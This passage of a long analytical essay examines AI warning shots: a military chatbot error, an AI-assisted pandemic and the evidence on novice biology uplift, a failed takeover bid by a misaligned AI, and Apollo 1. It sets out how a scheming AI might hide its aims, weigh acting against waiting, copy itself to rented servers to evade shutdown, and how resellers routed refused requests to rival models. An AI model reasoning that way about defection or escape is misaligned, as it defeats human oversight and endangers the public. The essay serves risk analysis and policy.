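The military had some good reasons for secrecy. Details of the incident could reveal which ships it watches and how it intercepts signals. But it could have published the general lesson without naming the ship or the military's sources. The AI laws in California and New York did not require it to report the incident, because they place reporting duties on developers and not on armed forces. Nobody outside the government has been able to examine the records, whereas outside researchers did examine the records of the Hugging Face break-in.

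No change in military practice is on the public record. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying the output. Hegseth's strategy, released in January, aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. The senators complained that the strategy treats safeguards as obstacles, and that the administration had revoked National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era order on AI in national security. Special Operations Command may have tightened its own rules in private, but analysts elsewhere may never have heard about the mistake and could still repeat it.

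The senators want standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of finished intelligence reports. No organisation could meet that standard, since even human analysts have never kept all their own errors out. A more modest rule would require analysts to label any claim that came from a chatbot and check it against the original source before circulating it. If the analyst had followed such a rule, someone would probably have found the mistake before any aircraft took off.

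## A pandemic made with help from AI

No known outbreak has come from a pathogen that someone made with AI's help, so this case is a projection. The AI would only have to answer questions for a person who wanted to release a dangerous pathogen. It would not need to make plans, hide its actions or have goals of its own. The person would do the physical work, and the disease would then spread by contagion. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so a new disease can kill on this scale without the use of armies or factories.

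Of the six abilities in the sample full set, the AI would supply part of one, the weapon.

### Five stages

An attacker would have to complete five broad stages: learning what to do, working out why attempts fail, obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the pathogen. AI probably helps most with learning, since it can explain technical literature to someone who could not understand it alone. It may also help with troubleshooting if the person can describe the problem accurately. It can help less with obtaining materials, because someone has to pay for them, take delivery and satisfy any supplier that checks its customers. A person still has to do the laboratory work and release the pathogen.

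The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, as in the O-ring model. The figures below are made up for a case in which AI helps only with the first two stages.

| Stage | Novice | Novice with AI | Biologist | Biologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Troubleshooting | 10% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Materials | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
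| Laboratory work | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Release | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All five | 0.02% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

AI makes this novice 20 times as likely to succeed, even though it doesn't help with the last three stages. The biologist's chance only doubles, but it starts much higher, so helping one biologist adds more risk than helping five novices. The online essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* similarly argues that help to experts matters more and will come first. But there are far more novices than biologists. Very few people in either group would want to start a pandemic, which could kill them and their families too.

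A novice who couldn't complete the laboratory stage would fail no matter how much AI advice they had on the other stages. Much of the research is therefore about whether beginners can do the practical work.

### Trials with novices

AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

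The results in a real laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

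Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. On one core task, keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

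The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A later analysis suggests that wrong advice explains some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one core task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had credited 56 people with asking for the right materials, but only 29 of them had used both the right materials and the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the hands-on part, a rate of 41%, against 21% on the original count. The success rate for beginners in general may be lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues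 also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so the same trial might well turn out differently today.

Even a repeat with newer models would rely on proxy tasks, safe exercises that call for similar skills, because researchers couldn't ask volunteers to make something dangerous. Proxy tasks can show whether AI helps people acquire those skills, but not whether someone could carry out the whole project in secret. Active Site made the work easier than an attacker's would be by providing a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and by not requiring participants to join the steps into one continuous project. But participants had only four hours a day, could not ask another person for help and had less reason to persist than a committed attacker. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether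 such trials overstate or understate the effect in the real world.

It is also unclear how much a given improvement in laboratory skill would add to the risk of an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters in a companion survey thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. Their forecasts for the trial itself were poor. They had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish.

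### Is laboratory skill still the main barrier?

Many sceptics point to the need for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that past programmes were limited less by access to information or materials than by the need for this expertise and for an organisation able to retain it. Sceptics often cite the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists. It tried to use biological weapons before its 1995 gas attack on the Tokyo subway, but none of those attempts is known to have infected anyone.

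In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term covers very different skills. Beginners can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent engineered pandemics, and draw mainly on their own years in laboratories.

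The Active Site trial offers some evidence for each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells growing within eight weeks, which many experts would have expected to be difficult. Yet more than nine in ten of all participants failed to finish the core tasks. The two sides mainly disagree about which skills the easiest dangerous route requires, and people who know the answer have good reason not to publish it.

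The argument also matters less for trained biologists, who already have the skills. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether AI helps experts in a physical laboratory.

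### What developers say about their own models

In July 2025, OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat a new model as having High capability in biology and switched on the safeguards its framework requires at that level, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It did not have definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for how much a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos 5.1 model as having crossed the lower threshold, though it said this was hard to establish with confidence.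 It concluded that the model had not crossed the higher one.

The evidence for the second conclusion comes mostly from expert judgement. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved them useful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5.1 produced few original ideas, its first plans were too optimistic, and its answers dismissed practical obstacles until users objected.

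In a less reassuring exercise, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other three. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. Five teams are too few to prove much, and they were planning a defence rather than an attack, but the exercise suggests that AI can make up for a good deal of missing expertise at the planning stage.

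Anthropic set these thresholds and judged its own model against them. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, asks Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. OpenAI has allowed some outside checking. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability in the model that OpenAI released on 17 November.

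The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by experts from many countries, describes the same uncertainty across the industry. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The report also covers specialised biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and developers have made 61.5% of those fully open. Only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards.

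These tools are hard for beginners to use, but a general-purpose agent could run the tools for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining agents with these tools may create risks that neither creates to the same degree alone. Agents may also take over some of the practical work in automated laboratories. OpenAI has begun to test how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its model can carry out unaided (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

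### Safeguards and their limits

Developers mostly rely on classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block dangerous requests. A model may also refuse by itself, which gives some protection if a classifier fails. SecureBio found that, with the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help users get around the checks meant to stop dangerous orders of genetic material. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

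Strict filters also block a lot of legitimate science. In August, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on its Fable 5 model by about 85% because they were stopping so many harmless requests, though it still barred work in virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Real attempts to get past the filters show how hard it is to separate legitimate research from weapons work. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support a weapons programme. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, its filters confined a researcher to its weakest models, which gave little more than clerical help. In another, a model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour because the stated aim was to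 make a virus less harmful. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

All of this is voluntary in the United States. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) cites Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as saying that no federal policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks that could threaten national security. A company's safeguards also don't prevent misuse of rival models with weaker safeguards, or of models that anyone can download and modify.

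### Where an outbreak came from

If somebody did cause a pandemic with help from AI, investigators would first have to discover that the outbreak was not natural, which can take years even when nobody has used AI.

*How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a 1984 attack in which members of a religious movement in Oregon contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants, hoping to keep people from voting in a county election. More than 700 people fell ill. Health officials at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers, and the truth emerged about a year later, after the movement's leader accused some of his followers and police searched its laboratory. In 1979, an accident at a Soviet military laboratory killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

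A pandemic would be harder to trace than either, since the first cases might be in another country and the disease might spread widely before anyone noticed. In 1977, an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned and went around the world. It had barely changed in the meantime, so most specialists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established which. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

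### Tracing the AI's part

If investigators found that someone had made the pathogen, they would still have to find out whether AI had helped. They can sometimes tell from a pathogen's genes that a person altered them, but not whether that person learned how from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

Evidence of AI's help would have to come from people and records. It might be easy to find if police seized the attacker's laptop, or if the attacker was as careless as the hacker in Mexico, who left conversations with Claude open to the public. Otherwise, investigators would depend on AI companies, and Anthropic's cases suggest that any one company might have little evidence. One platform served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It used a service that does not keep the content of conversations, and it sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude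 would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Another reseller passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, making them look as if they came from a single account. Someone who ran a downloaded model on their own computer would leave no company records.

Even complete records might leave the purpose of the research unclear. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from Anthropic's cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The researchers themselves may not know whether their work has such a connection. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

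There would then be an argument over whether the AI had made any difference. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *R*, the share of successful AI-assisted attacks that would have failed without it is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

With Active Site's estimate of a 1.4-fold effect, that share is about 30%, so a company could say that its model probably hadn't mattered. With a fivefold effect, the share is 80%. Active Site's estimate comes from novices doing a single safe task with 2025 models, and it may be far too low for a real attack. But the company's lawyers could point out that five people in the trial completed the core tasks with only the internet.

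The reporting duties in state law would not settle the matter, since a developer can't report help that it does not know it gave.

### Millions of deaths and no warning about AI

People expect pandemics, since influenza alone caused them in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, well before AI could have helped anyone make a pathogen. A new pandemic whose origin stayed unknown would therefore be weak evidence about AI, however many people it killed. Governments would probably spend more on vaccines and disease monitoring, which would be worthwhile in any case, but people who already suspected AI would have little evidence to convince anyone else.

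If investigators identified an attacker, people would direct most of their anger at the attacker, as they do after a cyberattack. The public might learn of AI's role only at a trial, a year or more later. By then the developer might have withdrawn the model and could say that its newer ones had better filters. Meanwhile, the disruption from the pandemic could weaken oversight of AI just as models were improving.

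Early proof that AI helped, such as a full set of transcripts on a seized computer, could quickly lead to strict controls on what models may say about biology. Those controls might prevent a second attack, but they would do much less to protect against a misaligned AI. The public would have seen a model obey a murderer, with no sign that a model might one day act on aims of its own, so the obvious remedy would be to make models refuse such people.

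## A failed bid for power by a misaligned AI

Nobody has yet caught an AI trying to seize power over the world. A failed attempt would be the most direct warning of a takeover, because it would show an AI acting against humanity for its own aims, whereas a hacking campaign or pandemic planned by a human shows what AI can do for bad people. An AI with only some of the abilities needed for a takeover might make such an attempt. For example, it might be excellent at hacking but bad at planning, or have a weapon but no way to keep its data centres running afterwards. Researchers have argued since at least 2020 about whether such an AI would try, and much of the argument is about whether an AI too weak to win would know that it was too weak.

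### Why an AI might wait until it could win

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked other researchers for examples of warning shots. He set a high standard, requiring that the event change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed the risk. His own example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and succeeds only in North Korea. He did not find it very plausible, because he saw only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail. He thought an AI in that range would probably realise this and wait, and he put the chance that one would gamble anyway at about 5%.

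Evan Hubinger, now an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He argued that the first advanced AIs would be very similar. Training an AI costs far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies, and other organisations would buy the same system or imitate how it was made. If that system were deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaved well in training to hide other aims, the others would be too. They could agree to turn on people irreversibly and at the same time, and no single AI would expose the others by acting early.

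A commenter on the post objected that this would require AIs to jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated revolt, with no clumsy attempts in between. A second commenter replied that the argument needs only gradual improvement in three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed now. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, an AI that is too weak to win will know it and will be able to hide what it wants. The first serious attempt then comes when it can succeed. The commenter compared this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown steadily for months.

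The weakest-link argument still implies that no takeover will happen before an AI has the last ability it needs. But people may not learn about the danger in the years before then, because an AI that understood its position would behave well during that time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects some warnings from weaker systems, which are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will notice. He expects fewer as systems grow more capable, whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem. A more capable AI can better predict what its developers are looking for and what misbehaviour they would catch. Training may also teach it to hide. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn either not to lie or not to tell lies they can detect, and they would see the same behaviour in both cases. Incidents then become rarer, and developers may conclude that they have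 fixed the problem or that the earlier incidents happened because the AIs were stupid.

Carlsmith also says there might be almost no period of open misbehaviour. An AI needs some understanding of the world to see that money and power would help it, and with much the same understanding it would see that getting caught would hurt it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more categorical. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because an AI able to kill everyone doesn't make mistakes that let people switch it off at the last second. They think a disaster that served as a warning would almost have to come from a much weaker AI, and people might then treat it as a problem with weak AI. They also think the growing danger is hard to see, since an AI a tenth of the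 way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Each escape attempt would be slightly more competent than the last and would get less attention.

The claim that a superintelligence would not blunder is persuasive, but an AI could bid for power before becoming superintelligent. It might be well beyond today's models and still be capable of a serious mistake. How long AI stays at this intermediate level depends on how fast it improves, which the claim doesn't settle.

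### Smaller deceptions on the way

The first commenter on Hubinger's post eventually granted that there might be no failed AI takeover before a successful one, but didn't think this mattered much. The commenter expected AIs, like humans, to deceive people without waiting until they could take over the world. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money, for example, which would itself be a warning. The second commenter answered that the executive would try to get the money back or shut the AI down, so a scheming AI would have a reason to avoid small crimes too. The exceptions would be an AI that could get what it wanted before anyone noticed, or one that could use the money to put a copy of itself out of reach.

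The first commenter then gave numerical estimates for various warnings. The commenter assumed that AI improves without sudden jumps, and that AIs able to do the damage deliberately will be doing much of the world's work before anyone has solved the problem.

| Kind of warning | Example | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, mostly lost trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its owner would disapprove | 95% |
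| Moderate harm, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major harm | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from everyone, including its users | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI releases a pathogen meant to kill everyone, and it doesn't work | 20% |

These are one person's guesses from the time of GPT-3, a far weaker model than any in wide use now. Their author called the 20% little more than a refusal to rule that outcome out. The order still looks about right. The July break-in at Hugging Face belongs somewhere near the second row, though the agents hardly tried to deceive people. No recorded incident matches the third or fourth row.

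The two commenters also disagreed about how people would respond to weak warnings. One thought institutions would become only moderately more careful, and that much more caution would take a failed takeover. The other expected weak warnings to increase caution greatly. So far the evidence favours the first view. After the break-in, OpenAI changed its monitoring and California sued, but Congress passed no law in response.

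### Why an AI might try too early

Waiting makes sense only for an AI that expects to be around later. Developers retrain and replace their models every few months, and an AI that expected to lose its aims in the next round of training might prefer a poor chance of gaining power now to no chance later. Hubinger answered that the replacement would probably have similar aims, so the outgoing AI would lose little by leaving the plan to it. His critic asked why their aims would be similar. Companies adapt models to different jobs with different data, so two misaligned models won't necessarily want the same things.

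The July break-in partly supports Hubinger, since most of the agents ran on one model and the message board's founder handed its work to a newer agent. But those agents had similar goals because OpenAI had given them similar tasks. Nobody has shown that a hidden goal carries over from one generation of models to the next.

An AI might also misjudge its chances. Its abilities are uneven, and a system that finds software flaws better than any person may be much worse at predicting what a frightened government will do. It cannot practise a takeover either, because a realistic rehearsal would probably expose it. One person who answered Kokotajlo's question imagined an AI that doesn't understand that it runs on a physical machine, and so wrecks the data centre it depends on.

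Some AIs might make a hopeless bid for power even if they judged their chances correctly. An AI that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to care what happened to it afterwards. Another might seize computers by force to control its reward signal, the score that training taught it to pursue, and then do nothing further. Either could do great damage and still leave humanity in control.

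The most thorough case for early failures is *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the blogger titotal (2024). The title refers to a player in a well-known video of the game World of Warcraft who charges at the monsters while his teammates are still planning, and gets them all killed. titotal argues that even if most AIs plan carefully, the worst forecaster among them could carelessly attack first and ruin the others' plans in the same way.

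titotal illustrated this with a simulation. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten. Their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so most are close. Yet the first attack usually comes after about 3.8 years, because among a thousand estimates there is nearly always one that is far too low. In a version where developers release better AIs over five years, the typical first attacker is more than seven years short of the preparation it needs.

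The result depends on the AIs making independent mistakes. If each is as likely to guess too high as too low, the chance that none of *n* independent AIs attacks too early is

(1/2)ⁿ.

With ten AIs that is about 1 in 1,000, with three it is 1 in 8, and with one it is 1 in 2. A thousand copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistake, so they may count as only one or a few. Hubinger's assumption that advanced AIs will be alike therefore weakens titotal's argument as much as any claim about how intelligent they are. Today's market has several leading developers and many models that anyone can download and modify, which supports titotal's argument, but the least capable of those models may be too weak for their attempts to alarm anyone.

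titotal also found conditions under which the careful AIs win. If the early, overconfident ones think they need decades, and ability improves fast enough, a later AI with a short and accurate plan can strike before the early plans are ready. titotal thinks this unlikely.

A failed bid for power could still kill millions of people, as in Kaj Sotala's example of an AI that is destroyed during its attack on civilisation. People would certainly take the attack as a warning if they could establish that an AI was responsible.

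### The choice in numbers

Let *p* be an AI's chance of success if it acts now, *P* its chance if it is still running later, and *q* the chance that its developers replace it first. If it cares only about winning, acting now is better when

*p* > (1 − *q*)*P*.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of seizing power now and a 60% chance later. If it is 95% sure that its developers will replace it first, waiting gives it only a 3% chance, so it should act now even though it will probably fail. If it puts the chance of replacement at 50%, waiting gives it a 30% chance, so it should wait. The two options are equal when the chance of replacement, *q*, is about 92%, so an AI that judges the odds correctly gambles only if it is nearly certain that it will be replaced.

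Hubinger's point about successors adds a term to the value of waiting. Let *s* be the chance that the replacement shares the AI's aims, and suppose that such a replacement would also succeed with probability *P*. Waiting is then worth (1 − *q*)*P* + *qsP*.

| The AI's situation | Acting now | Waiting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement 95% likely | 5% | 3% | Acts, and probably fails |
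| Replacement 50% likely | 5% | 30% | Waits |
| Replacement 95% likely, with a 10% chance that the successor shares its aims | 5% | 8.7% | Waits |
| Replacement 50% likely, and the AI wrongly believes it has a 40% chance now | 5% (it believes 40%) | 30% | Acts, and probably fails |

These figures are invented, but they show how little it takes to remove the reason to gamble. In the first row, even a 4% chance that the successor has the same aims would make waiting slightly better. The figures also show that an AI with no need to hurry can still make an early attempt if it badly overestimates its chances. Overconfidence is a likelier cause of a failed bid than the prospect of replacement, because the latter requires an AI to be almost sure both that it will be replaced and that nothing like it will follow.

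The inequality treats failure as no worse than replacement, though an AI might care what people did after a failed attempt, such as searching for its allies. It also oversimplifies by assuming that an AI either wins everything or gets nothing. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) accounts for losses from the conflict itself and for the chance that humans shut the AI down while it carries on working. But it assumes that an AI that confronts humans always wins, so it doesn't cover failed attempts.

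The most important omission is that an AI could cooperate. Suppose people offered it a modest but guaranteed amount of resources, to use for its own ends, if it behaved. An AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, and had a 5% chance of winning everything, would want more than 5% of everything. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that would settle for much less, because each additional unit of resources is worth less to it than the last, as money is for most people. If it valued a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, a guaranteed 0.25% would be worth as much to it as a 5% chance of everything.

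Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* explores such bargains with AIs that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. These AIs may have few other good options, and a deal with them could help people stop more dangerous later AIs. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, and a weaker one would accept only if it believed that people would keep their word, perhaps years later, to an AI they had caught plotting against them.

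If a deal required the AI to admit its aims, people would get a warning without an attack. But a company could explain away a confession much more easily than an attack, by saying the model was telling its questioners what they wanted to hear.

### Survival outside human control

An AI could also escape without trying to rule anyone. It might copy itself to computers that its developers don't control, pay for them with money it had earned or stolen, and move whenever somebody found it. If the copies multiplied, they would be a rogue AI population, but this would not be a takeover, because humanity would still control its own future. The AI would need hacking, money, concealment and probably some persuasion, but not a weapon that could defeat an army or, as long as people were selling computing power, the ability to run physical industry.

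A crude attempt might not require an AI to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent could copy the files that hold its instructions and memory to a rented server, open an account with an AI company, and keep running through that company's ordinary paid service. Once the company noticed, it could easily stop the agent by closing the account, which would cut off its access to the model.

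METR judged in early 2026 that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments inside AI companies, but could not make them highly robust. According to the newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, they lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. METR expected the robustness to increase substantially within months, and Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast after the July break-in. The companies gave METR unusual access, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its findings.

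Surviving outside a company is harder in some ways, because the AI has to find and pay for its own computers, and easier in others, because nobody there is responsible for watching it. Anthropic once associated its fourth safety level with AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, according to *The Problem*, an essay on extinction risk. A system that lasted three weeks before someone shut it down would fall well short of that level, but it might still defraud many people to pay for its computers.

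Most of that harm would be small and scattered. Fraud that paid for a few hundred rented machines would fall far below the billion-dollar threshold in California and New York, and the victims might never learn that no human directed it. The evidence could still be unusually good if investigators seized a running copy of the AI, because they could examine its files and show that nobody was giving it orders.

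Even then, it might not persuade many sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to find the evidence that would most change their minds. The strongest candidate was a finding by evaluators that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without help. Sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the chance of doom from 0.1% to 1%. A reasonable person might support much stricter rules because of a tenfold increase, but someone who puts the chance at 1% still thinks AI will almost certainly not end the world. An actual escape would presumably change sceptics' minds more than evidence that an AI could escape.

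Escape would also change the AI's choice between acting and waiting. Its developers could no longer replace it at will, so an AI that had faced a 95% chance of replacement might now face only a 50% chance of capture, and in the example above it would do better to wait. But it would stop improving unless it could train itself, while companies and governments got newer models to hunt it with. If its later chance of success fell from 60% to 8%, waiting would give it only a 4% chance overall, and acting immediately with a 5% chance would again be the better choice.

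## What Chernobyl, COVID-19 and Apollo 1 show about learning from disasters

People who hope an early AI disaster would prevent a worse one are relying on experience with other dangers. Aviation is safe today largely because investigators spent decades finding out why aircraft crashed. Writers on AI risk also often discuss the Apollo 1 fire, the Chernobyl explosion and COVID-19, from which people learned very different amounts.

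### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed the three astronauts inside during a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The pressure also stopped the crew from opening the inner hatch.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the Apollo 1 fire as an example of a disaster that people learned from. They argue that NASA's engineers could work out exactly what went wrong because they understood every component, and that this is why six of the next seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. They compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison. They write that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare but never finds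 the cause.

The Apollo 204 Review Board never conclusively identified what started the Apollo 1 fire, though its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives an electrical arc near the cabin floor as the most probable cause. The board did establish that a spark could kill three people because the cabin was full of combustible material and vulnerable wiring, and nobody had prepared for a fire on the ground. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme, about 1,500 people supported the inquiry. Investigators took apart a nearly identical spacecraft to compare it with the burnt one, and a test fire in a full-scale mock-up closely matched the original.

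NASA could therefore make the spacecraft safer without knowing where the spark came from. *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that NASA's laboratories ran more than 3,000 tests on over 500 materials. Engineers replaced the nylon and designed a hatch that opened quickly. NASA also set up a flight safety office independent of the programme office, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA Response to Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* (1968). In March 1968, after more than 140 full-scale fire tests, NASA announced that the cabin would hold 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen on the launch pad. Astronauts first flew the redesigned craft that October, more than 20 months after the fire.

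After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA kept pure oxygen for use in space because mixed gas had its own risks. It also examined the spacecraft's high-pressure oxygen system for similar dangers. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* reports that this examination missed the defects in a tank whose internal fire nearly killed the crew on the way to the Moon in 1970.

The new safety offices also had a weakness, because they got their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Spaceflight Now reported that the board also found NASA had never fixed the institutional failures behind the loss of Challenger in 1986. Replacing a hatch was easier than changing how managers treated warnings. Four months before Apollo 1, an executive at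 General Electric had warned NASA about spacecraft fires on the ground. The Senate committee's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) blamed complacency after years of successful tests with pure oxygen, as the research on near misses would predict.

### What developers can find out about a model

Apollo 1 supports a weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. The engineers had to know which conditions made the accident deadly and be able to check that their changes removed those conditions, but they did not have to trace every step of the accident.

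AI developers can do some of this. In May 2025 OpenAI published a partial explanation of why an update had made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users and agree with them. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Yudkowsky and Soares later said that nobody has done or can do a detailed analysis of what goes wrong inside a sycophantic model, but OpenAI had at least found a cause in the training. OpenAI also identified some causes of the break-in at Hugging Face, such as the impossible tasks, and tested changes by rerunning its models. Those reruns served the same purpose as the fire in the mock-up spacecraft and cost far less.

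Researchers can sometimes also examine a model's internal activity. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied models that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about just one. They found a pattern of internal activity that was partly responsible, and adjusting that pattern strengthened or weakened the behaviour.

These explanations are still much shallower than an engineer's account of a fire, because no developer can fully explain how a large model reached a decision. Chemists know what fire needs, so engineers can protect a crew from any spark, even an unforeseen one, by removing flammable material. Developers can remove impossible tasks from a test, but that eliminates only one cause of cheating, and nobody has a full list of the others. Unlike fire, a model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested.

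Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore too absolute about what developers can learn, since developers understand enough to make a particular incident less likely to happen again. But they are right about the more important point, that developers don't understand enough to rule out a different incident. Apollo 13 shows how hard it is to do that, even for people who built the machine from parts they knew.

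### Chernobyl

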